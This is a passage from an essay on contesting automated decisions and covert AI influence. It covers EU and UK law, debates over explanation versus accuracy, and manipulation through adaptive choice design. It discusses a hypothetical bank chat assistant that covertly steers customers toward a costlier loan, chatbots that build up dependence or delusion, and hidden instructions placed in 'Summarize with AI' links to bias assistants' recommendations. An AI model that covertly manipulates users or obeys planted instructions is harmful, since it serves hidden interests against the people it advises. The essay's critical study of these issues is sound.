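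Impartiality is the hardest of these requirements to meet. Sarra wants institutions to provide their own forum, faster and less formal than a court. But a bank's complaints department works for the bank, so it can hardly be impartial unless Ana can take the dispute further. Sarra keeps the courts available for this reason.

In *Contestable AI by Design* (2023), Kars Alfrink and colleagues turn the idea into a design framework based on a review of earlier research. They describe a contestable system as one that stays responsive to human intervention throughout its life. It has five features: safeguards against harmful behaviour, controls that let people adjust a decision, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let decision subjects or outsiders scrutinise the system. They pair these with six working practices, including assessing risks before building anything, bringing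 disagreement between affected groups into the development process, and monitoring the system once it is in use. The framework lists what designers should consider but does not specify how much of each feature is enough.

Moreira and colleagues try to measure contestability. They distinguish systems that are contestable by design, because people can inspect how they work, from opaque ones that people can contest only from outside, through approximate explanations, audits or appeals. Their overall measure for an AI system *A* is a weighted sum:

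Contest(*A*) = α × XLC + β × SLC + γ × min SR

Explanation-level contestability (XLC) holds if every decision comes with an explanation that gives each affected person a step they can take. System-level contestability (SLC) holds if each person could successfully challenge at least one decision, either by reversing it or by getting the system changed. SR is the rate at which a person's challenges succeed, and "min" is the lowest such rate among those people. The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts.

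Taking the minimum is a good idea, since it stops a bank from scoring well merely because customers with lawyers win their appeals. But a success rate is an awkward measure of justice, because a bank that made few mistakes would rightly reject most challenges, and this part of the formula would lower its score.

### Overseers who can be answerable

The loan officer who reviews Ana's score also needs to be able to contest it. Herman Veluwenkamp and Stefan Buijsman call this operator contestability in a 2025 article in *AI and Ethics*. They hold that designers have a duty to give the people who oversee an AI system the control they need to be accountable for its decisions. If an officer saw only a number and had no authority to depart from it, the bank can punish the officer, but that does not make anyone answerable for the decision.

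Control in this sense requires that the officer have access to the reasons that bear on the decision, and the authority and mental capacity to act on them. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman propose that designers build in "defeaters", a term from the theory of knowledge for information that undermines the case for a conclusion. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the conclusion is false, such as a new job that makes Ana able to repay. An undercutting defeater removes the support for the conclusion without showing that it is false. A warning that her debt record is five years out of date would do this, because the officer could no longer tell from the score whether she is a good risk.

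Workplace pressure can defeat oversight even when the reviewer has formal authority. Sarra describes a reviewer who must either confirm the machine's decision or explain to the organisation why a system that usually outperforms people was wrong this time. Confirming is safer, so the reviewer simply passes on the machine's decision. Civil Service World's *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform* adds that reviewers may not understand the system or have time to examine cases properly. How well overseers perform under such conditions is an empirical question, but a bank that allows two minutes per file has largely ruled out careful review.

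Operator contestability protects Ana only indirectly. An officer with good tools might catch the old car loan before the refusal goes out, but might also miss it. Ana's right to contest lets her contribute what she knows, and the officer's control means someone can act on it.

### Ana's challenge from notice to remedy

A challenge can fail at any point between the refusal and its correction, starting with notice. The bank has to tell Ana that it has refused her, that a scoring model played a part, and where and by when she can object. If she thinks a loan officer assessed her application, she will not know to ask about the data the model used.

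Next she needs the reasons, which show her that the file is wrong about the car loan. She may also object, for instance, that the bank's limit on debt payments makes no sense for someone whose rent is unusually low.

Her challenge consists of a letter from the car-loan company confirming repayment and her argument about the rent. The bank has to accept both as relevant. If an online form only let her tick "information incorrect", she could submit the letter but would have no way to make her argument about the rent.

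Someone who did not simply approve the original score then has to review the case, with access to the full file and the power to overrule the model. Rerunning the model on the same data will give the same answer, so the reviewer needs to correct the data, consider whether the limit should apply to Ana, and reply to both of her points.

The remedy is a new decision, and a loan if Ana qualifies. The record must also be corrected at its source, because a supplier that still lists the car loan will pass the mistake on to the next lender. If the reviewer upholds the refusal, Ana needs to be able to appeal to a body outside the bank, such as a regulator or a court. Speed matters at every stage, because a remedy does little for her if the house she wanted has already gone to another buyer.

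### What the GDPR gives her

European law covers these stages unevenly. Article 22 of the GDPR applies when a decision is based solely on automated processing of personal data and has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. In cases of contract or consent, the institution must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision.

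The word "solely" excludes most decisions in which a human has a real part. Under the data protection authorities' guidance, which Sarra discusses, a reviewer without authority to change the result does not count, so a bank cannot avoid Article 22 by having such a reviewer approve the decision. But if a loan officer genuinely weighs the score, Ana loses the article's protection. She also has no express right to contest under Article 22 where a law authorises the automated decision, because that law may provide other safeguards. Sarra thinks the article is hard to apply to nudging, since nudges leave people's options open. On that reading, the chat assistant that steered Ana toward the more expensive loan falls outside it.

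In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU Court of Justice broadened what counts as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. A bank had refused a loan to a German woman after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The Court held that an agency itself makes an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on its score. Otherwise, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation and the bank would not have one to give. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if no one invokes it, which was Sarra's position.

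*SCHUFA* helps with the problem of many hands because Ana can now take her questions to the supplier. But the court did not specify how strongly a lender must draw on a score for the rule to apply, so a bank that treats the score as one factor among several may still fall outside it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that Article 15 of the GDPR, on access to personal data, entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough. It may be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed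 information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests on each side.

The Court linked this right to the ability to contest decisions, because people need the information to use their rights under Article 22. But here too, the ruling does not cover decisions in which a human played a real part, and it does not entitle anyone to a different result. The Court accepts a form of explanation close to the one that worries Pamuk, since Ana could learn what would have changed the result without learning whether the lending rule makes sense.

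### The AI Act after the Omnibus

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies more widely. It covers decisions that an institution bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, even if a human makes the final decision. Most uses on the act's high-risk list qualify, including credit scoring and hiring. A person can demand a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 does not give her a right to have the decision changed, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to this explanation.

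Article 14 requires providers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance on it, override its output and stop it. These requirements resemble the conditions for operator contestability. Article 26 adds that the institution using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 applies to any system classified as high-risk, so nobody has to complain first. But it doesn't guarantee that an overseer will look at Ana's case, and it gives her no right to ask for that.

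Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Ana's bank therefore has no duty under Article 14 in December 2026.

It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. It is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But it depends on classification rules in that chapter, and a bank could argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk until those rules apply. Until a court decides, the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim.

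### Proposals in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, then loosened Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. While Parliament was debating the bill, the legal charity Public Law Project warned that it would lift the restriction on fully automated decisions except those that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant decisions, people rely on safeguards that let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result after the decision is made. As in the EU, these rules do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement.

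Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* warned that a government could use this power to waive restrictions where a human cannot practicably influence the system. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights urged ministers to use their powers to strengthen the safeguards. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the committee wants regulations to make clear that having a "human in the loop" is not enough by itself, and that people must receive enough information to challenge a decision effectively. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) says the committee is concerned about reviewers who lack the information or independence to scrutinise an output.

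The Joint Committee on Human Rights' own report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), objects that developers are too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. It calls for an AI Bill and a new regulator. As Mondaq describes the plan, the regulator could order remedies in individual cases without exposing people to prohibitive costs, which would give Ana a forum outside the bank. Institutions would also have to disclose their use of AI systems that significantly affect people. According to the wording quoted in Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026), they would have to explain what the AI "is being used for". This duty would not require an institution to explain why it refused someone, so the ability to contest a refusal would depend largely on the separate proposal about information for challenges.

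None of this creates a right until the government or Parliament acts. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that it did not consider the challenges insurmountable under current legislation. The Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the government's response promises to keep the existing framework under review but does not commit to an AI Bill or a statutory oversight body.

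## The view that accurate decisions matter more than explanations

Explanations and appeals help Ana only after the bank has misjudged her. With a better model, the bank might have lent her the money. Suppose the bank can choose between a simple model that is wrong about 10 applicants in every 100 and an opaque one that is wrong about 7. If it picks the simple model so that it can explain its refusals, three more applicants in every 100 get the wrong decision. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls the general form of this reasoning the Better Decision Argument. According to this argument, principles that seem to give people a right to a human decision give them only a right to a better one, whether a person or a machine makes it.

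The bank faces this choice only if the opaque model is more accurate. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) cites four studies that found no clear inverse relation between accuracy and explainability. Defenders of accuracy have no reason to oppose an explainable model that is just as accurate, so their case concerns decisions in which explainability would reduce accuracy.

### Medicine without explanations

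The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors already use many treatments without being able to explain how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Structural engineers understand the relevant causes well enough to explain why a bridge will stand, but doctors' knowledge of causes is patchy, so they often have better evidence that a treatment works than for any theory of why.

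Doctors have also chosen treatments based on false theories. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning, which clinical trials eventually disproved. Nor can doctors always say exactly what their everyday judgements rest on, such as their estimates of how a patient's age or other illnesses will affect a treatment. London concludes that it is "a lethal prejudice" to have a blanket preference for simpler models without evidence that some benefit to patients makes up for the lost accuracy.

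In a well-known counterexample, a neural network (a model that learns patterns from many past cases) predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients because hospitals usually send them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who needed urgent treatment would therefore have neglected people in serious danger. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could inspect and adjust. London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different task. He is right, but somebody has to notice that the tasks differ, which is easier with a model that people can inspect.

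*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends explanation by arguing that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems even to more accurate black boxes. However, explanation software may not give them what they want. According to *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, it can provide information about individual predictions but does not establish biological causes, and it may raise, lower or leave unchanged a doctor's trust in the system.

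London wants regulators to approve each system only for specific tasks that tests show it performs accurately, much as they approve drugs for particular conditions. Developers would compare the system with standard care in trials, and auditors would check it again as medical practice changed. He expects these rules to promote accountability and prevent arbitrary interference in patients' lives. This could well count as accountability under Bovens's definition, but the forum would be the regulator, so patients would be protected but have no say.

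The comparison with medicine is weaker for decisions like Ana's. A patient can refuse lithium, wants the same thing as her doctor, and doesn't need to know how the drug works to plan her life. Ana cannot opt out of the bank's decision, the bank's interests differ from hers, and her plans depend on its rules. A closer medical parallel would be a hospital that used an opaque model to decide who received a scarce liver.

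### Trust and bias without explanations

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) argue that reliability can justify trusting a system that nobody can explain. As Buijsman reports their position, a doctor may trust the chemotherapy dose that an AI system recommends if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Reliability depends not only on test results but also on how people specified, coded and maintained the system, and on expert knowledge of the subject. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would not count as reliable even if it did well in a technical test, because experts do not think faces reveal criminality.

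Buijsman points out that being justified in believing a result is different from being justified in acting on it. He therefore connects the view to Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, on which a procedure is just if it leads to the right result often enough. In a criminal trial, the usual example, a wrong verdict can still be justified if the court followed a just procedure. But courts achieve good results partly by giving the accused a lawyer and letting higher courts review the verdict. Someone who judges procedures by their results therefore has a reason to value the chance to contest decisions.

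Another worry is that opaque systems hide discrimination. Maya Krishnan (2020) replies, in Buijsman's summary, that investigators can find bias by looking at how outcomes are distributed, and that developers can correct it with techniques that do not require an explainable model. But ProPublica and Northpointe both relied on outcome figures in their dispute over COMPAS, so such figures can show a disparity without settling whether it is unfair.

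### Explanations that institutions may be unable to give

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can supply what a right to explanation demands. In her view, an explanation identifies difference makers, factors without which the decision would have gone another way. How much detail people need depends on their purpose. A woman whose mortgage application fails may learn that her lack of long-term loan history made the difference. This tells her what to change, but to judge whether the rule is fair, she also needs to know why loan history counts. A long loan history might be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it might just go along with being rich.

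Taylor sees three problems with this right. First, in a complex model, nobody may be able to identify which factors made the difference to a decision. Second, an automated system has no reasons of its own, and she compares asking it for them to asking a cloud why it rained. Third, the right would require banks, hospitals and police forces to disclose far more than anyone ever demanded of bank managers or actuaries, so its benefits would have to be very large to justify the burden.

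She recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If the decisions consistently favour the rich or hold back social mobility, that is enough to justify a political response, and nobody has to establish the intentions behind them. She compares this to the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists think.

The absence of reasons is less of a problem for Vredenburgh, who wants the institution to justify its rules. Taylor replies that institutions usually keep their reasons secret. But legislators can end this secrecy, though they cannot make a complex model simple. If secrecy excused a bank from giving reasons, the bank would have a motive to keep them secret. Taylor accepts that people could reasonably ask a company for its reasons once it became more open.

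Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that the most plausible versions of the right are unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what people want from them. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. Ana's old car loan may be one of them. Rarity matters less than they suggest, because nobody knows in advance which refusals rest on a mistake, so the bank couldn't limit its explanations to the people it had misjudged.

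### When checkable reasons make decisions worse

In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz examine informed self-advocacy, the interest on which Vredenburgh bases the right to explanation. To serve that interest, they argue, an explanation must be reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that someone can check it independently. If the bank blamed Ana's debts when the model had rejected her because of her postcode, she could pay off the debts and be rejected again. She would also not know whether to act on the bank's explanation if nobody could check it.

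Cordasco and Véliz argue that reliability and verifiability conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where people have to discover the criteria and cannot set them beforehand. They argue that AI systems face a structurally similar conflict. For example, the owners of a small firm hiring its first designer may find out what they need only by comparing the candidates' work. If they had to use criteria that an outsider could check, they might fall back on degrees and years of experience and hire a worse designer. They could instead trust their judgement and write down checkable criteria afterwards, but those would not be their real reasons.

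Requiring reliable and verifiable explanations would therefore regularly make such decisions worse. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot justify a general right to explanation.

How much this conclusion rules out depends on which decisions are open-ended. Tax offices and welfare agencies mostly apply criteria fixed in advance, as does a bank with a set limit on debt payments. Scoring models are harder to classify. The bank knows that it wants to predict repayment, but it uses the model to identify which facts predict it. If that makes lending open-ended, the argument covers most models that learn from data. But if a decision is open-ended only when nobody can say beforehand what would count as success, as with the designer, the argument covers far fewer of the decisions that worry Vredenburgh.

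Vredenburgh could also accept explanations that are not fully reliable. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) reads her as allowing simplified and somewhat inaccurate explanations as long as they suit the stakes. A rough account of the lending rule may be all Ana needs to plan, although it would mislead her if it left out the postcode. By Vredenburgh's standard, a loss of accuracy defeats a right only if the burden is intolerable, which depends on how much accuracy the bank would lose.

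Cordasco and Véliz accept that institutions sometimes owe demanding explanations on other grounds, namely legality, fairness and trust. On legality, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, interpreted this to mean that lenders could not use a model's complexity as an excuse for failing to explain a refusal. The bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the statutory duty remains. A Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027 will require explanations of consequential decisions.

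An explanation might be needed for fairness, when an employer rejects far more applicants from one ethnic group than from others, or for trust, when patients have to rely on a hospital's judgement. Each of these reasons depends on a particular law, suspicion or relationship. Ana's wish to understand and plan her own life would not be enough by itself to justify one.

### Accurate models and the decisions people make with them

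Buijsman argues that even if only outcomes matter, a model's accuracy does not determine them, because in high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision. If a loan officer ignores correct scores or follows wrong ones, the bank may decide no better than it did without the model. Buijsman cites experiments in which people made both mistakes. He thinks good explanations would help people judge when to follow a model, but concedes that the usual explanation methods have made little difference so far.

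Institutions also have to correct mistakes after a decision. Buijsman sees no good alternative to an explanation when someone like Ana accepts the data but disputes how the bank reasoned from it. Developers also need to know what went wrong. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the cause was easy to guess from the moon's shape and colour. Subtler mistakes are harder to diagnose from a system's outputs alone. A bank might therefore make better decisions over several years with a model that is slightly less accurate at first but easier to correct.

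This reply depends on how people and systems perform in practice. Buijsman grants that if an opaque system still gives better results despite these difficulties, nobody who cares only about outcomes can object to it. But he also argues that even if the outcomes were exactly the same, it would matter whether people could steer those outcomes themselves.

A strict demand for explainable systems would keep AI out of high-stakes decisions, because nobody can yet properly explain the outputs of the most advanced systems. Buijsman proposes that people should instead be able to explain the final decision without referring to the opaque system. In one project on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, an AI system suggests hypotheses to consider and tests that would reduce the uncertainty. The doctor then bases the diagnosis on the test results and can use them to explain it. In a Swedish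 study of breast-cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined each patient's scans independently, and the patient had further tests if either found something suspicious. One health insurer automatically pays claims that receive a high score and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without help from AI.

Ana's bank could copy the insurer by having the model approve the clearest applications and a loan officer decide the rest. The officer wouldn't see a score and would give reasons for any refusal, so Ana would have someone who could explain the decision and reconsider it. But if officers judge difficult cases less accurately than the model, the bank would still lose some accuracy in exchange for explanations. The model would also still determine which applicants had to wait for an officer. If it sent applicants from one district to officers more often, the officers' reasons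 wouldn't reveal this, but an audit of outcomes could.

### Autonomy as an outcome

Some writers who put less weight on explanation still take autonomy into account. London thinks testing helps protect it. Taylor lists autonomy among the goods that explanations are meant to promote. She hopes that attention to outcomes can promote it instead, but admits it is unclear how well this would work. Lara (2025), in *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems*, accepts that opacity erodes autonomy in principle, but argues that institutions can sometimes be justified in using systems they cannot explain.

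Lara's position is the easiest to defend. An error rate does not measure whether people could understand a decision or affect it. Vaassen's imagined GOV-1 program chose candidates at least as well as any alternative, but the student still could not tell how to prepare. Someone who cares only about outcomes could count her ability to plan as an outcome, but then the most accurate system would not automatically be the best. The dispute would be about how much that ability matters compared with correct decisions. It may matter little to an unconscious emergency patient and a great deal to a student choosing how to spend several years. Autonomy is therefore a separate value from accuracy, though accuracy can sometimes outweigh it.

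Judging AI systems by their outcomes is useful when they steer people without their noticing. The practical claim to an explanation arises only when a system has restricted what someone can do, but a system can cause harm even when it refuses no one and no one complains. Taylor's examples of social harm include YouTube's recommendations, which some commentators blame for spreading conspiracy theories. An auditor could calculate how much extra customers paid after the bank's chat assistant steered them toward the more expensive loan, even if Ana never suspected anything.

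Accuracy is a poor measure of harm to autonomy. A credit score is accurate if borrowers repay as predicted, but a recommendation system may correctly predict what people will watch because it exploits a weakness or has changed what they want. Buijsman notes that accuracy is hard to define when a system's outputs affect the social setting it operates in.

Financial cost is a better measure, but it misses damage to authenticity when the person loses no money. For example, the assistant might steer Ana to the cheaper loan by exploiting a fear that she would disown on reflection. Researchers could count a choice as a harmful outcome if the person would disown it, but, as Prunkl concluded, they cannot identify such choices by watching behaviour alone.

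A further difficulty arises from Taylor's own example of YouTube, which might suggest a similar video simply because viewers tend to like similar videos, or because people who watch conspiracy theories are more likely than others to binge-watch. She calls the second reason more exploitative. The viewer could receive the same suggestion and watch the video for just as long in either case, so the outcome alone would not show why the site suggested it.

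## The view that covert influence escapes accountability

The bank's chat assistant steered Ana toward the more expensive of two loans, but she thought she had made up her own mind, so she had nothing to ask the bank about. Several writers on the ethics of technology regard this kind of influence as a threat to autonomy in itself. Their work supports the argument that explanation, appeal and review cannot protect people from influence they don't notice, even if these safeguards work well for refusals.

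### Manipulation as hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation by contrasting it with persuasion and coercion. Its example is a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late in summer. She persuades them if she points out that customers shop later on long evenings, or offers overtime pay. She coerces them if she leaves them no acceptable alternative, for instance by threatening their jobs. Either way, the staff know what she is doing and take it into account. A manipulator influences people's decisions without their awareness, usually by exploiting a weakness in how they decide.

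Nearly everyone shares some of these weaknesses, such as giving too much weight to the first number they see. Others vary from person to person, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money. The manipulator doesn't have to lie, and everything the assistant told Ana about the two loans may have been true.

Cass Sunstein, who helped develop the theory of nudges, objects that it is hard to say what has to be hidden. A government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets doesn't explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that people can rely on safe assumptions. Smokers can guess that health officials want to discourage smoking. But if the alcohol lobby had bribed the officials to drive smokers to drink, the public would rightly feel manipulated. By this test, Ana's case depends on what the bank's customers can safely assume. Most people expect a salesperson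 to favour the profitable product, but they don't expect this of an assistant the bank presents as a neutral adviser. Some philosophers think manipulation can also be open, but the argument about accountability depends only on the hidden kind.

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue that manipulation harms people even when it leaves them better off. Someone who is secretly induced to eat well and exercise becomes healthier, but he no longer understands his own conduct. They compare him to a person who loses a lifelong bad habit overnight and is pleased but also confused and suspicious. They also quote Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even though a decorator might do it better. Manipulation therefore always harms autonomy, although a large enough benefit, such as saving a life, can outweigh that harm.

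Susser and colleagues also hold, less convincingly, that people can be manipulated into doing what they would have done anyway. Suppose Ana wanted low monthly payments from the start and would have taken the longer loan whatever the assistant said. Her reason was her own, and she would probably stand by it after learning that the assistant had steered her. The bank seems to have wronged her by trying to get around her judgement, rather than damaged her autonomy. Rubel and colleagues similarly distinguished wronging Loomis from harming him.

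Their definition also counts hidden influence as manipulation only if someone intends it. If the bank trained its assistant to increase revenue, the assistant might start putting the expensive loan first. The bank chose the goal, but its staff may not have planned or foreseen the method. Covert influence also includes this unplanned steering, which is no easier for Ana to notice.

### Choice environments that adapt to each person

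A choice architecture is the setting in which people choose, including how the options are arranged. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler use the example of a cafeteria, where people tend to take whatever is at eye level. A manager who puts the healthy food there is nudging them, which means steering them without forbidding anything or significantly changing what it costs. In *Invisible Influence*, Susser asks what would happen if the cafeteria were different for every person who walked in. Websites and apps already work like this. They can change the options and their presentation for each user, and for the same user at different times, using data about that user's interests and weaknesses. Susser calls these adaptive choice architectures.

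People also stop noticing these systems as they get used to them. Martin Heidegger observed that someone hammering a nail focuses on the nail and notices the hammer only when it fails. Susser thinks phones and websites recede from attention in the same way. Designers usually want this, because people find it irritating when a device gets in the way of what they are trying to do. Someone can therefore use an adaptive system for hours a day without thinking about how it presents her options.

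One of his examples is Garmin Connect, an app for people who wear fitness trackers. When a user walks less than usual, the app shows a graph of the decline beside a list of healthy work habits, one of which is an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. Another example is Uber's map for drivers, which originally used colours to mark high demand and showed the exact extra fare in each area. In October 2015 Uber removed the figures but kept the colours, so drivers who had learned to follow the colours might travel to an area without knowing what they would earn there.

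Some pressure of this sort is open. Uber also queues the next ride before the current one ends, which gives drivers little time to decide whether to stop. Susser and colleagues do not regard this as clearly manipulative, because drivers can see what is happening.

*'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2016) describes how companies use large amounts of data to shape the information people choose from, steering their attention and decisions in directions the companies prefer. Yeung calls this hypernudging. A hypernudge can be adjusted continually in response to one person's behaviour and to patterns across a whole population, so it may exploit a tendency that the person has never noticed in herself.

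Companies commonly publish a statement about how they use data and ask people to agree to it, an approach known as notice and consent. Yeung argues that individual consent of this kind does not settle whether hypernudging is legitimate. One difficulty is that if Ana accepts "personalised suggestions" when she opens her account, she cannot know what the bank will later learn about her or how its assistant will use it. She would also have a lot to understand. Susser and colleagues point out that, to neutralise manipulation, people need to know who is influencing them, by what methods and why. A notice short enough for most people to take in would leave out most of this.

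Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that people may be unable to resist a social robot's influence even when they know how it works, much as filmgoers grow attached to characters they know are fictional. Their argument applies only partly to Ana's text chat, because they think physical robots provoke stronger reactions than characters on a screen.

### What accountability presupposes

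These observations can be combined into an argument that the usual safeguards are insufficient. To hold an actor to account for what it did to someone, people usually need four things:

1. an identifiable decision to examine;
2. an affected person who knows about it;
3. a standard for what that person would otherwise have chosen;
4. a judge whose own judgement the actor has not affected.

Covert influence can remove conditions that explanation, appeal and review may depend on. If they do depend on those conditions, a bank could run all three perfectly and still leave people unprotected against covert influence by its chat assistant.

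A refusal is an identifiable decision, but the assistant decided nothing about Ana in the chat, and the only obvious decision was her own. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) finds the same difficulty in chatbots that people use for companionship and advice. Harm can build up over many conversations as small affirmations strengthen a delusion, or as the chatbot gradually becomes an exclusive companion and human company starts to seem like an effort. Each reply may be warm and appropriate, so someone reviewing them one at a time would find nothing wrong. In Ana's case, there may still be an identifiable earlier decision, since somebody at the bank approved the assistant and set its goals. But that decision was about customers in general, and the bank never notified Ana of it.

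Lack of knowledge is a more basic obstacle. Ana could begin to challenge a refusal because she was notified of it, but she receives no notice of covert influence. Susser and colleagues observe that people learn about manipulation only afterwards, if at all. Even if Ana were suspicious, she would have seen only her own conversation, so she could not tell whether the assistant presented the loans differently to other customers or had used something it knew about her.

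A reviewer who examines a refusal can compare it with the bank's lending rule and Ana's corrected file. To judge the chat in the same way, the reviewer would need to know what Ana would have chosen without the steering, which nobody observed. The meaning of "without the steering" is also unclear, because the chat has to present some loan first, and Thaler and Sunstein argue that anyone who designs a setting for choices will influence them. Ana may also have had no settled preference until the conversation gave her one. Susser and colleagues call manipulation a "success concept", so proving it requires evidence of the influencer's intent and the effect on the person. They think evidence of the effect will often be difficult or impossible to get.

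Finally, covert influence can affect the person who has to judge it. If Ana asks herself why she took the expensive loan, she will probably say that she wanted low monthly payments, which is what the assistant emphasised. The same can happen to a whole electorate. Susser cites a whistleblower's claim that Cambridge Analytica, a political advertising firm, used personality profiles to exploit voters' "inner demons". Voters are one of the forums to which governments answer, so a government that covertly shaped their beliefs would be influencing the people who judge it. Susser and colleagues admit that nobody knows how well the firm's methods worked. This part of the argument is also weaker for courts and regulators, because an official who reads the bank's records has not been influenced by its assistant.

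### Eight borrowers in a hundred

A constructed example shows how much the missing standard matters. Suppose that 30 in 100 customers choose the more expensive of two loans when they read about them on a plain web page, and 38 in 100 similar customers choose it when they use the assistant. If the assistant moves people only toward the expensive loan, 30 of those 38 would have chosen it anyway and the assistant moved the other 8.

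Ana is one of the 38. If nothing else distinguishes her from the rest, the chance that the assistant moved her is

8 ÷ 38 ≈ 0.21, or 21 per cent.

Civil courts commonly ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. Ana's claim that the assistant changed her choice would fail that test, as would the same claim from each of the other 37 borrowers. A court could apply its standard correctly in every case and reject all 38 claims, including the 8 that were true. The assistant would have to more than double the share choosing the expensive loan, from 30 to over 60 in 100, before it was more likely than not that a typical borrower with that loan had changed their choice because of it. A bank with 100,000 such customers could sell 8,000 extra expensive loans without coming near that threshold.

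The figure of 21 per cent is correct only if the assistant never talks anyone out of the expensive loan. If it persuaded 14 people to take the loan and talked 6 others out of it, the total would still be 38, but the chance that it had persuaded any one of those 38 borrowers would be 14 in 38, or about 37 per cent. From the totals alone, we can conclude only that it persuaded at least 8 people to take the expensive loan. This uncertainty counts against Ana if she has to prove her case.

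Evidence about Ana herself could also change the figure. The assistant would be much more likely to have changed her choice if she had written to a friend the day before that she had settled on the cheaper loan, and less likely if she had begun the chat by asking for the longest possible term. The record of the conversation might help, but the bank holds it, and Ana would first need a reason to ask for it. The calculation therefore shows that a bank can change many choices while leaving the typical customer unable to prove that it changed hers, though it doesn't rule out that a customer like Ana could find enough evidence.

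### Labels and citations

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, explain how influence can survive the obvious remedies: telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, labelling anything commercial and citing the sources behind each answer. They discuss answer engines, which search the web and combine what they find into a single reply. Companies now pay specialists to get their products into these replies, a business known as generative engine optimisation.

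The specialists write many pieces of text that resemble the questions people are likely to ask, so that answer engines will retrieve them. They add material designed to make an engine rank the product higher once it retrieves the text. They then post the texts on sites that the engines often cite, such as Reddit, and repeatedly question the engines to see what works.

Suppose Alice asks an answer engine for the best office chair, and a retailer has hired one of these specialists. On an ordinary search page, she would see a ranked list with labels on the sponsored results. The answer engine instead gives her a recommendation based on evidence that includes the promotion. She can't inspect how the engine found, ranked or combined its sources.

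Citations help Alice less than they seem to, because specialists in this business measure their success partly by how often an engine cites their clients. A link may lead her to a page that someone wrote to get cited. She can check whether the page supports the recommendation, but not which pages the engine left out, or why it compared chairs on back support and not on price. The company that runs the engine may not know about the promotion either. Wen and colleagues mention a Microsoft report of hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" links, meant to make assistants recommend particular companies.

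Wen and colleagues do not think that all such optimisation is harmful. They point out that most academic studies of it used fixed collections of documents, which reveal little about engines in everyday use. Their paper shows the opportunity for covert influence more clearly than it shows how often people buy the wrong product as a result. They argue that existing forms of disclosure do not reach the point at which the influence happens, and they call for disclosure within each answer, better ways to contest answers and outside tests of commercial influence.

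Ana's bank could easily meet the usual demands. The assistant could accurately introduce itself as the bank's AI system and link to the full terms of both loans, yet still steer her just as it did before. Experiments could test whether labels make people more careful, but Ana would not learn from these labels what the assistant had emphasised or why.

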